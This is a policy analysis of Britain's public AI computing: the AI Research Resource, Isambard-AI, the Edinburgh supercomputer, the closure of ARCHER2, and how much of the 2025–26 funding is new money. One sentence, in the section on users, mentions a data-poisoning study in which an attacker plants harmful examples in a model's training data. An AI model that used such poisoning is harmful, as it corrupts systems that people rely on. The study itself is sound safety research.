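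Giving start-ups time on a public machine is defensible. A start-up that trains its model in Britain may stay there, and the public may share in the returns. The argument grew stronger in June 2026, when a US export order led Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models from every customer. Hazell (2026), in *UK Sovereign AI*, argued that Britain needed models that no other country could switch off, though a British machine full of Nvidia chips gives only partial protection against American export controls. But giving time to start-ups leaves less for university groups, and the government has not published figures that would let outsiders judge the trade-off.

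### What users have done with the machines

Evidence of use is easier to find than evidence of results. Dawn had 140 users on 65 projects by March 2025, and Cambridge University Hospitals put the machine's eventual total at more than 350 projects, including studies of cancer vaccines. These counts show that outsiders used Dawn, but they don't measure how busy it was, since a project can use ten chips for a day or a thousand for a month.

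DSIT says a small company, Astronomical AI, used Isambard-AI to train and test models that read CT scans to help doctors diagnose lung cancer and plan radiotherapy. The AI Security Institute used the machine with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute for a study of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data. Other teams are modelling proteins involved in heart disease, mapping air pollution across the country to the square metre, and training language models that include Welsh, Gaelic and Cornish. Most of the University of Bristol's examples describe research in progress, as expected for a machine that opened fully in August 2025.

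Hazell, who works for the Bristol centre that runs Isambard-AI, wrote that the start-up Doubleword runs models there at 90 to 95 per cent lower cost than other leading providers. Doubleword's software may well be efficient, but the company gets its chips free, and Hazell did not explain whether its costs include them.

Better evidence may come from an initial evaluation by the consultancy London Economics, which the government published in November 2026. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) says the evaluation covers how officials set up the AIRR and how the service ran at first. There will be more to evaluate later, because most of the large allocations on Isambard-AI began in 2026.

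### 67 million hours against one machine

In June 2026 Sovereign AI announced that it would double the computing time available to the start-ups it supports. In three months it had received over 200 applications for a total of more than 67 million GPU hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026).

That amount can be compared with the most Isambard-AI could produce in a year, which is its number of chips multiplied by 8,760 hours. It has 5,448 chips, 168 from the first phase and 5,280 from the second. This total matches the 1,362 groups of four that the University of Bristol describes, though press releases often round it to 5,400.

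5,448 chips × 8,760 hours = 47,724,480 GPU hours

The start-ups had therefore asked for about 1.4 times the machine's maximum annual output. Isambard-AI would need almost seventeen months to do the work, with every chip running day and night and no other users. Actual output is lower than the maximum because operators stop machines for maintenance, parts fail, and chips sit idle while large jobs wait for enough of them to come free. At an assumed 85 per cent of the maximum, the year's output would be about 41 million hours.

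Requests overstate need, though. Applicants have good reason to ask for plenty of something free, some of the firms will not have qualified, and some projects will last longer than a year. But the average request was about 335,000 hours, well below the limit of 1 million, so most firms were not asking for the maximum. Even if Sovereign AI granted only a quarter of the hours requested, it would need about 35 per cent of Isambard-AI for a year.

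Sovereign AI gave neither the old allocation nor the new one in hours, so it is unclear how far the doubling goes towards meeting this demand. In April, before the doubling, the government said the fund would give start-ups computing "worth tens of millions of pounds" during the year. Isambard-AI costs at least £300 million over five to six years, or about £1.05 to £1.26 per GPU hour if it runs without stopping. At that rate, £20 million buys 16 to 19 million hours, a third or more of the machine's annual maximum. If officials valued the computing at commercial cloud prices, which are usually higher, the same sum would represent fewer hours.

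The doubling added no chips. Zenith added some capacity that summer, but a separate UKRI programme partly funds it, so AIRR applicants may have to share it with simulation users. Unless hours were going unused, most of the start-ups' extra time had to come from time that other users could have had.

### From an opening ceremony to an hour of computing time

A ceremony shows that a machine exists, but outside projects may not yet be running on the full system. Even once they are, researchers need to know how many hours are available to people like them. Isambard-AI offers them far fewer than 47.7 million hours a year.

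The open access call offered up to 8 million hours, about 17 per cent of the annual maximum. UKRI's *Turing AI Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships EOI for AI Research Resource* sets aside another 6 million hours over three years for holders of those fellowships, or about 4 per cent of the maximum each year. Sovereign AI's first six start-ups could use up to 6 million hours between them, nearly 13 per cent of the annual maximum. The AI Security Institute, later start-ups, earlier science projects and the small routes share what remains after downtime.

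A project that wins hours may not be able to use them on a given day. Successful projects in the open access call have quotas that spread their work over the project's life. UKRI and the government can also pause anyone's access to make room for high-priority projects or urgent national needs, though they promise as much notice as possible. This makes sense for a national machine that may have to help in a pandemic, but it gives a company with a product deadline a reason to keep a commercial cloud account.

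The open access call appeared in early June 2026 and closed on 17 July, and no project could start before 24 August. A university group that missed the deadline could still apply through Gateway or a separate call for cloud capacity. Gateway's limit of 10,000 hours over three months is equivalent to running four or five chips continuously on a machine that has 5,448.

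## What the government promised in 2025: a twentyfold increase by 2030

In January 2025, the Labour government promised to make the AIRR at least twenty times larger by 2030. Five months earlier, it had cancelled the exascale machine and £500 million for AI computing. The Treasury provided money in June, and in July DSIT said capacity would rise from 21 AI exaFLOPS in 2025 to 420 by 2030. The increase of 399 AI exaFLOPS is equivalent to nineteen more machines the size of Isambard-AI. DSIT also made promises about how it would fund and buy computers, but few of them include figures.

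### Where the twentyfold target came from

Matt Clifford, the technology investor who had advised DSIT, made 50 recommendations in DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), the first six of which were about computing. He distinguished three kinds of compute: "sovereign" compute, which the public sector owns or allocates; compute that private companies own and run in Britain; and foreign machines that British researchers use by agreement. He expected sovereign compute to be the smallest of the three, but wanted it so that the government could quickly direct it to national priorities and keep critical services running if the market failed.

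Clifford argued that a twentyfold expansion of the AIRR, which is sovereign compute, would let it train several AI models a year and keep it up to date for research. Demand was growing so fast, he wrote, that Britain had to "run to stand still". In two footnotes, he assumed that AI's computing needs would keep growing fourfold every year and that by 2030 each pound spent on GPUs would buy eight times as many operations.

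Under the second assumption, twenty times the original capacity would cost only about two and a half times as much as the original did, at 2030 prices. Buying some of the chips before 2030 would reduce that saving.

The first assumption is harder to reconcile with the target. Fourfold growth every year comes to about a thousandfold over five years, so a twentyfold increase would cover only a little over two years of that growth. Even if the AIRR reached 420 AI exaFLOPS in 2030, it would be far smaller relative to AI's needs than it was in 2025. Clifford did not explain how he derived the twentyfold target from fourfold annual growth. The target is easier to defend as the amount of compute the country could afford to provide for academics and start-ups, which mostly do not train the largest models. It does not support the government's statement that the expansion would help Britain "keep pace".

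Clifford did not consider simulation machines, though he urged ministers to settle the exascale question as soon as possible. The twentyfold target therefore excludes the Edinburgh supercomputer.

### What ministers agreed to

The government replied the same day. In DSIT's formal response, also titled *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), the answer to all six computing recommendations is "Agree", but in two cases DSIT offered less than Clifford had asked for:

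- Clifford wanted a long-term plan backed by a ten-year investment commitment. DSIT offered a ten-year roadmap and did not mention ten years of money.
- He wanted programme directors who could quickly give large amounts of computing time to promising projects, as DARPA, the American defence research agency, does with its grants. DSIT promised plans for allocating time but did not say it would appoint any directors.

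DSIT also promised to start work immediately on a new supercomputing facility that would at least double the AIRR's capacity, and to choose a site and suppliers during 2025. It did not repeat this promise in the July Roadmap. The only new AIRR machine to open by late 2026 was Zenith, which the government did not confirm until January 2026 and which is too small to double the AIRR's capacity.

### Two different sums of £2 billion

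On 9 June 2025, Starmer promised "an extra £1 billion" to increase the country's computing power "by a factor of 20" (UK government, *Prime Minister’s remarks at London Tech Week 2025*, 2025). Two days later, HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) allocated £2 billion to AI for the four years from 2026-27 to 2029-30, including the AIRR expansion. Edinburgh was separately promised up to £750 million, which the UK government called a "further" sum on top of Starmer's billion in *Scotland to host UK’s national supercomputer as Chancellor confirms £750 million investment*.

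In July DSIT announced up to £2 billion for public compute by 2030. This figure and the Treasury's £2 billion have only the AIRR money in common. The table compares the two, with details of the Treasury's figure taken from Civil Service World's *Spending Review* and Osborne Clarke's *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem* (2025). The last row is the remainder after subtracting the other items.

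| Item | Treasury: £2bn for AI | Compute Roadmap: up to £2bn for compute |
|---|---|---|
| AIRR expansion | About £1bn | Over £1bn |
| Edinburgh supercomputer | Not included | Up to £750m |
| Sovereign AI | Up to £500m | Not included |
| AI Security Institute | £240m | Not included |
| Remainder | About £260m, for courses, fellowships and AI adoption | Up to about £250m, for software, skills and other support |

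The £1 billion Starmer announced, the Treasury's allocation for the AIRR and the Roadmap's "over £1 billion" are the same money, which the government announced three times in six weeks.

This promise is much better funded than the one in 2023. The Spending Review set DSIT's research budget for every year to 2029-30, which covers nearly all the years when the AIRR's suppliers will have to be paid. DSIT planned to spend about £250 million on the AIRR in a first phase and about £750 million from 2027, with annual spending passing £300 million in 2029. That would be about 2 per cent of the £15.2 billion the Treasury has planned for DSIT's research in 2029-30. Spending later should buy better chips for the same money, but it leaves the most expensive year until last, when a later government could most easily cut it.

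TechMarketView commented in *Government commits £1bn to AI infrastructure development* (2025) that £1 billion could buy a twentyfold increase only because Britain was starting from a modest base. This is partly right, but the plan also relies on chips delivering much more compute per pound.

Ministers and officials have sometimes been imprecise about these sums. In January 2026 Starmer wrote that the government had "committed £2 billion to expand UK compute capacity twentyfold by 2030", but only about half of that money is for the expansion. In the same week the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) changed "up to £2 billion" to "over £2 billion" in a press release. By April the DSIT minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) had gone back to "up to" in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament.

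### The promises without numbers

Stable funding was probably the most important of the other promises for researchers. When DSIT published the Roadmap, most public research computers were due to reach the end of their lives within 18 months. DSIT called this a "cliff-edge". It promised a multi-year funding model and regular replacement of national machines, with enough notice to plan for each one. It also said the successor to the next Edinburgh machine will take over "with no loss of service".

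In March 2026 the National Audit Office reported that ARCHER2 would close in November, at least 13 months before its replacement could come online. UKRI hoped to reduce the disruption by paying for a few smaller machines and giving ARCHER2's users priority on them. DSIT's funding also stops in 2030, with only an intention to renew it in the next Spending Review.

DSIT wanted to mix owned machines with rented cloud capacity. It also wanted private partners to help design and build new AIRR machines, and perhaps run them, as long as the government kept strategic control and the public kept its access.

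Clifford and DSIT both wanted the AIRR to have several chip suppliers so that it would not depend on one. In 2025 Nvidia's chips provided about nine-tenths of the AIRR's capacity. In the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Mian, DSIT's permanent secretary, said his department would once have bought whichever chips seemed fastest, probably from "one or two American companies". Zenith's chips come from AMD, which is also American, but they have made the AIRR less dependent on Nvidia's prices and delivery times.

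DSIT also said it would reserve "a portion" of the AIRR for new kinds of chip and other unproven technology. To help newcomers compete, UKRI would publish a library of test programs based on real research. Buyers often test a new chip against criteria written for established products, so they may reject one that would suit the researchers' own work.

DSIT did not say how large the reserved portion would be, how many suppliers would be enough, or how much of the AIRR it would rent. It could keep the promise on new chips by reserving either 1 per cent or 20 per cent of the AIRR. Only the capacity target is precise enough for an outsider to tell clearly whether the government has missed it.

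### Progress by January 2026

In *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026), DSIT reported that the government had met 38 of Clifford's 50 recommendations. This total is a poor measure of progress on computing, because it gives publishing guidelines on datasets the same weight as building a supercomputer.

DSIT said it was "already making good" on the twentyfold commitment and gave Isambard-AI as its first example, but the target's baseline includes Isambard-AI. According to DSIT's infographic for the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), capacity rose from 2 AI exaFLOPS in 2024 to 21 in 2025, and the target of 420 is twenty times the 2025 figure. The tenfold rise came from Isambard-AI, which the Conservatives had announced in 2023. In January 2026 no machine that would count towards the rise from 21 to 420 had opened.

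DSIT could have set an easier target of 40 AI exaFLOPS, twenty times the 2024 capacity. It started instead from 21 AI exaFLOPS, roughly the capacity of Isambard-AI alone. Including Dawn would have raised the starting point to 23 and the target to 460.

The progress statement also listed the expansion at Cambridge, which became Zenith, and up to £250 million that DSIT had "earmarked" for cloud capacity. A month earlier Kendall (2025), Kyle's successor as technology secretary, had told MPs about £250 million for free computing as part of a package of "new reforms and investment". The amount matches the roughly £250 million that the Roadmap had assigned to the AIRR's first phase, so it was probably the same money.

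The National Audit Office was more critical of DSIT than DSIT had been of itself, concluding that DSIT and UKRI had been "too slow to replace ageing supercomputers". It credited the Roadmap with a plan to replace ARCHER2 and connect the country's scattered machines, and thought making Edinburgh a national centre could help officials spot problems earlier. Its findings on computing mostly concern ARCHER2, its replacement and quantum computers, so they are better evidence of DSIT's past record than of whether the AIRR will reach its target.

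DSIT updated the Roadmap in April 2026 without changing the target or the sums. The government's website now attributes the document to the Starmer government, which does not in itself cancel any of the promises.

### Public computers and private data centres

The government often announces private investment alongside its own. *Engines of AI primed to accelerate new breakthroughs, economic growth*, the government's press release for the Roadmap, covered both the opening of Isambard-AI and the "billions in private investment" that Scotland and Wales could expect. Much of that investment is for AI Growth Zones, areas where the government helps developers of large data centres get planning permission and electricity.

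The private sums are far larger. By January 2026 the government had named five zones and attributed £28.2 billion of investment to them. Its infographic gave a total of £68 billion in pledges since January 2025, more than sixty times the £1 billion Starmer promised for the AIRR. In June 2026, the week of the AI Hardware Plan, the government's *Britain powers ahead on AI with billions of pounds of new investment* announced over £6 billion more, including £2 billion from AMD and £1.7 billion from the cloud company Nebius.

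Electricity gives another comparison. DSIT forecast that Britain would need at least 6 gigawatts of data-centre capacity suitable for AI by 2030, three times the capacity of all its data centres in 2025. Isambard-AI's site has 5 megawatts, less than a thousandth of that. DSIT wanted each of the main Growth Zones to supply at least 500 megawatts, enough for a hundred Isambard-AIs. Even so, Kendall said Britain "shouldn’t try to outrun the US or China" on data centres, according to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*

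None of this private investment counts towards the 420 AI exaFLOPS unless the government rents some of the capacity for the AIRR. Private data centres sell time to paying customers, so a university group with no money for cloud computing gains nothing directly from a new one. Their owners can also delay or shrink projects if demand falls.

Clifford's definition of sovereign compute is a better test of which capacity is public than ownership, because DSIT intends to rent some of the AIRR from cloud companies. The definition includes any capacity that the public sector allocates, whoever owns the building. For the first Growth Zone, at the UK Atomic Energy Authority's headquarters in Culham, the government planned for a private partner to build a data centre, starting at 100 megawatts, and hoped to secure some of its capacity for public use. Under this definition, only that part would be public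 compute, even if ministers announced the whole site as a single investment.

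## Whether a cancelled project came back: the Edinburgh supercomputer since 2025

In June 2025, ten months after Labour cancelled the £800 million exascale machine at Edinburgh, the Treasury promised up to £750 million for a simulation machine there. The new project, the NNSS, has the same host as the old one and a firmer budget, but the government has not promised exascale speed, and the machine will open about two years later than the original was meant to. ARCHER2, which the NNSS will replace, was due to close in November 2026, at least 13 months before the new machine opens.

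### The two plans compared

| | Exascale machine, 2023–24 | NNSS, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | £800m | Up to £750m |
| State of the money | No approved business case | Included in the 2025 Spending Review |
| Promised speed | Exascale | Among the world's top five, by the rankings of July 2025 |
| Design | 24,000 GPUs | A large GPU system; details to follow the choice of supplier |
| Purpose | Simulation and AI | Simulation and AI, replacing ARCHER2 |
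| Building | New wing at Edinburgh | Enlarged computer room at Edinburgh |
| Planned dates | Installation from 2025 | Service from the first quarter of 2028 |

Ministers named the 2023 project after its speed. The new name, Next National Supercomputing Service, does not commit them to any speed.

Some of the groundwork survived the cancellation. EPCC is reusing a computer room that it built with the university in 2019 and 2020, and a 30-megawatt power connection that they secured around the same time. Builders are increasing the room's capacity from 6 megawatts to 30, of which the computer can use 24. The earlier project would probably have needed similar work, since its 24,000 GPUs would have used about 22 megawatts if each drew as much power as one of Isambard-AI's chips.

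### What the £750 million pays for

The money covers infrastructure, power, hardware and operational staff, according to EPCC's *Next National Supercomputing Service*. In a notice to suppliers, UKRI (2025) estimated its budget for the computer itself at £300 million to £330 million including VAT, or at most 44 per cent of the total. The main building contract, with Robertson Construction, is worth another £53.6 million, according to *CR4 Supercomputer Preparation Project*, a listing on the contract-tracking site Stotles.

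That leaves roughly £370 million to £400 million for everything else, and electricity could take a large part of it. A machine drawing 24 megawatts continuously would use about 210 million kilowatt-hours a year. At an assumed 20p per kilowatt-hour, that would cost £42 million a year, or £210 million over five years. UKRI planned a supply contract running to August 2031, with a possible extension to 2033. The Spending Review period ends in 2030, so later running costs may depend on the next review.

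The £800 million announced in October 2023 came without a comparable breakdown, so the £50 million difference between the two totals means little. If the earlier sum was mostly for hardware, the new project has less than half as much to spend on the computer, but if it also covered years of electricity and staff, the two budgets are close. In 2023, Coveney and Highfield estimated that an exascale machine alone would cost at least £500 million, well above what UKRI now plans to pay for hardware.

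### Exascale or something less

In July 2025 DSIT projected a capacity that would put the NNSS "in the top 5 supercomputers of today", but gave no figure in exaFLOPS. Only the first three machines on the June 2025 TOP500 list had reached exascale. The fifth, Microsoft's Eagle, had a Linpack score of 0.561 exaFLOPS, so the NNSS could meet the projection with a little over half the speed of an exascale machine. The projection also refers to the 2025 rankings, and a machine that would have come fifth then will probably rank lower in 2028.

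The NNSS should have enough power to reach exascale. Isambard-AI scores 0.2165 exaFLOPS on Linpack at a 5-megawatt site. At the same efficiency, 24 megawatts would give about 1.04 exaFLOPS.

Money is a tighter limit, and past prices lead to very different estimates of what the budget would buy. Isambard-AI and its data centre cost over £200 million. At that price, UKRI's £275 million before VAT would buy about 0.3 exaFLOPS. But EuroHPC, the European supercomputing partnership, agreed in 2023 to pay €273 million (about £240 million) for JUPITER, which reached exascale. Newer chips should offer more performance for the money, but 64-bit speed has improved less because manufacturers have concentrated on the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses.

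EPCC expects a machine similar to the large European ones, so JUPITER is the better guide to its speed. That suggests the NNSS will probably be at or near exascale. Parsons wanted twice exascale speed, which looks hard to afford.

### The timetable since July 2025

DSIT originally expected the machine to open in 2027. In October 2025 UKRI planned to publish the tender on 4 February 2026 and start the supplier's contract on 1 September, but warned that the tender date depended on DSIT and the Treasury approving the business case. In the spring Parsons was still hoping that the procurement would start soon. It began at the end of July, almost six months late, presumably after the approvals came through. Parsons now expects UKRI to announce a winner in early 2027 and the service to start in the first quarter of 2028.

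On 30 July 2026, UKRI amended its tender notice to say that it would not go ahead with the planned procurement (Cabinet Office, 2026). UKRI had decided that the contract was exempt from the Procurement Act on national security grounds, so the amendment does not mean that the government had cancelled the machine a second time. It is consistent with Parsons's account if UKRI is running the competition outside the Act.

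UKRI did not describe the security concern. It referred to recent government guidance, probably the *Guidance to Procurement Policy Note 025*, which lists AI as one of four critical sectors and lets public bodies claim the exemption case by case. The exemption may be justified for a machine that could hold sensitive data, but it removes the Act's usual duties to publish tender and award notices, so outsiders following the project will depend more on what UKRI and EPCC choose to announce.

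Robertson was due on site on 25 May 2026, and workers had completed the building's steel frame by 22 September, when Narayan, the AI minister, signed a beam. The next day, O'Sullivan (2026) reported in *Structural beam of new national supercomputer signed by Britain's AI minister* that the facility "nears completion". The building contract still had almost fifteen months left, and the computer had no supplier.

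The service is due to start in the first quarter of 2028, and Robertson is due to finish the building work on 17 December 2027, fifteen weeks before that quarter ends. At Bristol, several months passed between the installation of Isambard-AI's second phase and its full opening. To open on time, the Edinburgh supplier will probably have to start installing equipment before the builders have finished. EPCC has helped to run the procurement for the first time, and Parsons, who chairs the group in charge, hopes this will shorten the time between installation and service. Even so, early 2028 is plausible for the first users but optimistic for the full machine.

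### ARCHER2 closes before its replacement opens

Two of UKRI's research councils paid for ARCHER2, which serves academic researchers. The ARCHER2 service told users that their access would end on 20 November 2026. If the NNSS opens between January and March 2028, the gap between the two services will be 13 to 16 months.

Parsons wrote that UKRI had "inexplicably" decided to close ARCHER2 more than a year before the new machine would arrive. EPCC operates ARCHER2, so he has an interest in keeping it open. The argument for closing it is that old machines do less work for the same electricity and the money can go towards newer ones, but this depends on the newer ones being ready.

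NERC (2025), the research council for environmental science, warned users in September 2025 that it could not guarantee computing time after November 2026, and suggested other public machines or commercial services. In *Applying to use high performance computing services*, UKRI told applicants who would need a machine like ARCHER2 after its closure to select ARCHER2 on the form anyway, until it had confirmed what would be available.

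Users also had to move their data, because they were due to lose access to ARCHER2's main file systems when it closed. EPCC offered some space elsewhere but warned them not to expect it to hold everything.

### The National Compute Resources

UKRI's main answer to the gap is a set of smaller machines called National Compute Resources (NCRs), which also replace an older group of mid-sized research computers. In March 2026 UKRI announced £76 million for four NCRs, about a tenth of the NNSS budget. UKRI's *New national computing resources to open doors for researchers* says this pays for equipment and five years of service, up to 2031. Two existing machines bring the total to six.

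Some NCRs use GPUs and others use central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that ARCHER2's users wrote their programs for. The last column below shows what the ARCHER2 service told departing users about access.

| Machine | Host | Type | Open to applicants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baskerville | University of Birmingham | New money, GPUs | No |
| Charger | University College London | New money, CPUs | No |
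| Cirrus | EPCC, Edinburgh | New money, CPUs | Yes, academic and industrial |
| Isambard 3 | University of Bristol | Existing machine | No general access |
| Mary Coombes | Hartree Centre | Existing machine | Industry only |
| Zenith | University of Cambridge | New money, GPUs | No |

An academic making a new application could therefore use only one of the six. UKRI was moving some ARCHER2 projects directly to the new machines, so their researchers had better access than the table suggests. Zenith is also part of the AIRR, so a total of national capacity should include it only once.

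UKRI had expected at least two of the four newly funded machines to launch in summer 2026. In August, Cirrus (2026) was still the only NCR in operation. It had been expanded from 256 to 640 nodes (the separate computers that make up the machine), giving it 184,320 processor cores, compared with ARCHER2's 750,080. Cirrus's cores are newer and faster, but even if each did twice as much work as one of ARCHER2's, Cirrus would have only about half of ARCHER2's capacity.

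Cirrus will still matter after the NNSS opens because some simulation programs run only on CPUs, and rewriting them for GPUs can take years. With both machines at Edinburgh, researchers can use the same storage for both and keep running older programs on Cirrus while they adapt them.

### Restoration or loss

There is a good case for calling the NNSS a restoration. Researchers will get a large GPU machine at the site chosen in 2023, probably at about the speed they were first promised, and this time the Treasury has agreed to pay for it. Parsons was disappointed by how slowly Britain had moved, but noted that the wait had given researchers time to adapt many common programs to GPUs. Several important ones should work from the first day. ARCHER2 runs almost entirely on CPUs, so some of its users would have been less prepared for a GPU machine in 2025 or 2026.

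The main loss is time. Under the 2023 plan, the first phase would have been in place before ARCHER2 closed, so researchers could have moved across gradually. Now many will have to move to a smaller machine and then again in 2028. A doctoral student who started in autumn 2026 could spend almost half of a three-year project without a national machine of ARCHER2's size.

The 2024 cancellation caused only part of the delay. Ghahramani's panel wanted full exascale by 2026, but the original project would probably have missed that date. It still had no approved business case when Labour stopped it, and ARCHER2 had opened eighteen months late. The cancellation left Edinburgh without funding for ten months, and the expected opening has slipped by up to a year since the funding returned. The gap in service is also partly due to UKRI's separate decision about when to close ARCHER2.

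### How to compare a revived project with the original

The NNSS, rather than the £750 million AI machine, is the successor to the exascale project if judged first by what each will replace and who will use it.

Budgets can be compared only if the cost of the computer is separated from the building and running costs. The speeds of both machines need to be in the same unit, and a promised ranking needs a date. Opening dates should refer to the same stage, since "installation from 2025" and "service from 2028" describe different events. It also matters whether the old machine will stay open until the new one is ready, because even a fully restored project can leave users without a comparable machine for a year.

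UKRI's choice of supplier in early 2027 should settle most of the remaining uncertainty about the NNSS. The machine's expected Linpack score, or at least its speed in 64-bit arithmetic, would show better than a number in AI exaFLOPS whether Edinburgh was getting the exascale machine it lost in 2024, because the AI figure alone can't establish that.

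## How much of the £1.1 billion plan of June 2026 is new money

Between £333 million and £983 million of the £1.1 billion in the AI Hardware Plan was money that ministers had not promised before. The range is wide because the government has never clearly said whether the £750 million AI supercomputer comes out of the "over £1 billion" it promised the AI Research Resource in 2025. It probably does, which would put the new money near the bottom of the range, at about 30 per cent of the plan.

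### What adds up to £1.1 billion

DSIT gave the total as "over £1.1 billion" without showing how it calculated the figure. The plan gives amounts for five items that do not overlap, and these add up to £1,118 million. The table is therefore an unofficial reconstruction of the total.

| Item | Sum | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| AI supercomputer for the AIRR | £750m | £400m of specialised chips; £350m for conventional hardware, a data centre and other infrastructure |
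| Hardware innovation | £120m | Grants and prototypes for chip companies, and a laboratory that tests new AI hardware |
| Hardware security | £18m | Research on chips that are harder to attack |
| Skills | £80m | Student bursaries, doctoral training and work in schools |
| Playground Global fund | Up to £150m | Investment in AI hardware companies based in Britain |
| **Total** | **£1,118m** | |

Playground Global is a Silicon Valley investment firm, and the £150 million for its fund would come from the government-owned British Business Bank. The £1.1 billion total must include the bank's money, because the other four items come to only £968 million. The sum would be exactly £1.1 billion without the £18 million security programme, so that programme may be why DSIT wrote "over".

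DSIT also described the £1.1 billion as "public and private investment", but all five items are public money. Playground will also raise private money for its fund, but DSIT gave no amount for that, and the five items already add up to almost the whole total. DSIT may have meant that the plan would attract private investment. If it did count some private money, the public share of the plan is smaller than it appears in the table.

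Several other figures in the announcement are parts of these five. The £400 million for chips is part of the £750 million, and consists of £150 million for the advance market commitment and £250 million for a later purchase. The test laboratory, the Scaling Inference Lab, gets at least £20 million of the £120 million for innovation. The announcement also includes two separate sums of £150 million, one for buying chips and one for investing in the companies that make them.

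Press reports made some of this harder to follow. In Reuters' *UK sets out $1.5 billion AI hardware plan with supercomputer, chip funding* (2026), the $1.5 billion is the £1.1 billion converted to dollars. A reader could mistake it for a total of £1.5 billion, because Reuters also wrote that the plan "builds on" a £400 million commitment that Starmer had announced earlier the same day. Raconteur, a business magazine, reported that the government would spend £520 million on buying or developing chips, a figure that adds the whole innovation budget to the £400 million.

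### What lies outside the total

The £750 million for the Edinburgh simulation machine is outside the plan.

The £1.1 billion cannot include the £500 million Sovereign AI fund, because adding the fund to the other five items would give more than £1.6 billion. The fund is easy to count by mistake because DSIT listed it in the plan under investment, next to the Playground fund, and said it would put money into British chip companies. Its money is not only for chips, however. In a written answer on the day of the plan, *Sovereign AI Fund*, Narayan (2026) described "around £500 million" that covers equity investment, research funding and access to public computers, among other things. The fund usually invests between £1 million and £10 million in a company, according to Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment*.

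Some of the support in the plan has no separate price:

- The National Cloud Infrastructure Programme, which DSIT called "multi-billion pound", will buy cloud services for government. British chip companies may win some of that business, but none of the money is set aside for them.
- UK Export Finance, the government's export credit agency, can help companies finance overseas sales.
- The Compound Semiconductor Applications Catapult, an existing technology centre, gets a shorter name and a new focus on AI hardware.

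The Scaling Inference Lab also has £50 million from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research. That money came before the plan, and DSIT did not count it in the £120 million.

Confusion about what the sums cover has continued. In December, the summary of EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards £146.8 Million AI Hardware Contracts to Three Firms* (2026) referred to "the £750 million AI Research Resource", giving the price of one planned machine as that of the whole programme.

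### Which items were new

DSIT called some items new and others expanded, and gave enough detail to separate new money from old in every item except the supercomputer. The last two columns show how much of each item is new if the supercomputer's £750 million adds to the AIRR's earlier budget, and how much is new if all of it comes from that budget.

| Item | Sum | Already announced | New if the £750m is extra | New if it is not |
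|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI supercomputer | £750m | £100m for advance chip purchases, and possibly all the rest | £650m | £0 |
| Hardware innovation | £120m | Nothing identified | £120m | £120m |
| Hardware security | £18m | Nothing identified | £18m | £18m |
| Skills | £80m | £35m | £45m | £45m |
| Playground Global fund | Up to £150m | Nothing identified | £150m | £150m |
| **Total** | **£1,118m** | | **£983m** | **£333m** |

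The UK government said that £45 million of the £80 million for skills was new, which leaves £35 million from earlier. Two parts of the package are entirely new: a £12 million centre for doctoral training in chip design, and £20 million to support 500 more doctoral students. The remaining £13 million of new money must have gone to the existing semiconductor skills programme, which now has £48 million in total. The programme's undergraduate bursaries rise from 300 in the 2025-26 academic year to 400 and then 500.

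The extra £50 million for advance chip purchases is new to that scheme, but it may not be new to the AIRR, since DSIT could have moved it from another part of the AIRR budget.

The Playground money is the least certain of the new sums. It is a maximum, and when ministers announced it, the bank had not finished its checks on the fund or agreed the legal terms. It also differs from a grant because the bank will own a stake in the fund and hopes to make a profit.

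### Whether the £750 million was already promised

The main evidence that the £750 million is extra is the word "new". The UK government's press release announced "New £750 million for a national AI supercomputer", which most readers would take to mean new money. In the plan itself, DSIT wrote of "a new £750m heterogeneous AI supercomputer", where "new" could equally describe the machine. DSIT also said that £100 million of the chip money was old, so a reader could reasonably infer that it would have said so if the remaining £650 million were old too.

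There is stronger evidence that the £750m was not new money. Seven weeks later, DSIT wrote in its notice to possible hosts that it would "continue the AIRR expansion programme by investing £750m". Narayan (2025) had told Parliament in October 2025 that the Treasury had funded this programme in that year's Spending Review. The wording of the notice does not settle the matter, because a government can continue a programme with additional money, but "continue" would be an odd word to use if the programme's budget had just grown by three-quarters.

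The amounts also match. In the Compute Roadmap, DSIT had set aside about £750 million for the AIRR from 2027, after a smaller first phase. The new machine costs the same. DSIT wants the machine's two phases to go live in early 2028 and in the 2029-30 financial year, so most of the spending will fall in years the Roadmap already covered. If the £750 million for the machine were extra, DSIT would still have a similar sum to spend on the AIRR over the same years, but it has not announced another machine to spend it on.

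DSIT did not announce a higher total for the AIRR either. An additional £750 million would have brought the AIRR's funding to more than £1.75 billion, which ministers would have had every reason to publicise. In March 2026 Narayan still put funding for all public compute to 2030, including Edinburgh, at "up to £2 billion". In the plan three months later, DSIT again cited "over £1 billion of investment in the AI Research Resource". Mian, DSIT's permanent secretary, used the same figure when he told MPs that month that the expansion was funded. The government claimed an increase only in the money for next-generation chips, which it called "a significant increase on previous plans".

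The most likely explanation is that in June 2026 ministers decided what to buy with most of the money they had promised a year earlier. The matching amounts and dates would be a remarkable coincidence if there were two separate sums of £750 million for the AIRR, but they aren't proof. A budget document that raised the AIRR's total, or a minister's answer giving the new total, would settle the question. Neither appears in the plan, the press release or the notice to hosts.

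Whether the £750 million is new money matters to the AIRR's users. If it is, the £400 million for specialised chips adds to whatever the AIRR was already going to buy. If it isn't, the £400 million has to come out of the money for the twentyfold expansion, leaving less for the conventional GPUs that most researchers' programs already run on.

### Why older money may be safer

The £333 million is the amount that ministers had not announced before, which is different from an increase in public spending. The 2025 Spending Review had already fixed DSIT's research budget for every year to 2029-30. Ministers launched the plan at London Tech Week, an industry event, rather than in a Budget, where the Treasury would have published the cost of each new decision. Unless the Treasury separately gave DSIT more money, the £120 million for innovation and the £18 million for security had to come from existing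 budgets that had no published purpose.

UKRI, which is helping to design the innovation programme, also works within a fixed budget. The Playground fund may be a new use for part of the British Business Bank's own capital. Leaving out the bank's £150 million would reduce the new money to £183 million, about 16 per cent of the plan. The plan may have added little or nothing to total public spending.

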